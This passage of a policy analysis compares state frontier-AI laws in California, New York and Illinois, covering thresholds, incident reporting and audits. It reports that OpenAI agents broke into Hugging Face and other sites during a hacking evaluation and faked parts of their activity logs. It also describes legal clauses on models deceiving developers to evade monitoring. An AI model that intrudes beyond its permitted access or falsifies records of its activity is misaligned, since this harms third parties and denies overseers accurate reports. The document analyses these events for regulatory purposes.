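California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require disclosure, so they depend less on companies' goodwill. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, which requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, though it can propose its own schedule. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the developer made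 them reasonably and in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It differs mainly in its shorter reporting deadline and its enforcer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's financial regulator gets broad powers to make and enforce rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds independent audits.

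| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Independent audit** | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| **Reports go to** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

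Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Because a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. New York's regulator could use its rulemaking power to require more detail.

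The computing threshold may also miss important models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Such estimates are uncertain, but more efficient training could produce a very capable model below the threshold. The EU applies its strictest duties to models starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and can also designate smaller models for those duties. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year.

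AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this light approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the summer incidents

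SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

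OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and there is no sign that they caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

That conclusion is open to doubt. Mission Local also reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit such deception. KQED reads it as covering OpenAI's evaluation, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The state could still argue that the deception did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation into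 the hack.

The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would have made no difference. Illinois uses the same four definitions, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York's deception clause has the same exclusion.

Constantin reports that the amendment OpenAI requested in August would extend the law to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information". This would cover the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI admitted within days, but might not cover the two incidents that outside researchers had to uncover. It probably would not cover the German wiki, where nobody has shown that the agents stole anything. OpenAI could argue that it would not cover RubyGems either, because the company says the agents retrieved only public information there.

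### Verification and compulsory auditors

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, called its approach "trust but verify". As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain it, companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. They propose that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They argue that early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks must be and which incident reports get attention first, will shape the state's approach for years.

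So far California has relied more on trust than on verification. Under SB 53 the state receives reports, but it has no power of its own to examine a model or send in an auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

OpenAI's voluntary investigation shows that a company can limit what outside researchers examine. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem.

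An Illinois auditor will have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

The Illinois audits have weaknesses too. The company chooses its auditor, who mainly checks whether the company followed a framework it wrote itself. Even state officials who request the report get a redacted version. An annual audit could also come many months after an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

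Legislators dropped audits from SB 53, but California has begun to prepare for them. An earlier draft had delayed audits to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another California Assembly committee analysis. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The newly proposed Assure Act would go further by placing outside auditors inside major AI companies and extending the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

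Auditors will also need employees who feel free to talk to them. SB 53 protects safety staff who report dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but this protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. If legislators make audits compulsory, they could close this gap by protecting anyone who answers an auditor's questions.

### One rule for all or closer supervision by record

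Regulators could apply the same rules and checks to every frontier lab, or supervise companies with poor records more closely. Equal treatment is predictable and hard to abuse, and it covers companies that volunteer nothing. Its main drawback is that a small staff spends as much time on reliable companies as on unreliable ones.

Suppose a regulator supervises ten labs and can carry out 12 thorough inspections a year. If it treated the labs equally, each would get 1.2 inspections a year. If it instead inspected the two with the worst records four times each, the other eight would each get one inspection every two years. Companies would then have a reason to stay in the rarely inspected group, as in Harrington's model.

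Gray and Deily's study of steel plants gives some support for using a company's record to predict its cooperation, but among AI companies a record seems useful mainly for predicting answers to similar requests. X's incomplete answers in Australia are a good reason to check its next answers to an information notice, but they give little reason to expect xAI to obstruct model testing.

A regulator also can't learn much from a company's record about how much harm a failure could do. The labs with the best records on voluntary commitments also build the most capable models, so a regulator that went by record alone would least often inspect the labs whose mistakes could be most dangerous. It would be safer to set the basic level of testing, auditing and reporting by a model's capabilities, and to add checks for companies that have answered late, falsely or not at all.

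Companies could object that this is unfair, since a record partly depends on whom regulators chose to investigate. It may also date from a previous owner or reflect a small company's lack of staff. A regulator could answer much of this objection by counting only findings that the company had a chance to contest, and by letting them expire after a few years. It should not count incidents that a company promptly reported itself, because otherwise the most open companies would have the worst records.

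Closer supervision can also threaten free speech. A regulator might use extra inspections to punish a company for criticising it, or to press a platform to remove lawful posts. Reporting requirements can raise constitutional problems too. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Reports on whether a model can help build weapons are further from political opinion, so they should be easier to defend. But the record regulators keep on a company should not include its leaders' views, its refusals to remove lawful content, or any court challenge it brings, even if these would help predict its behaviour.
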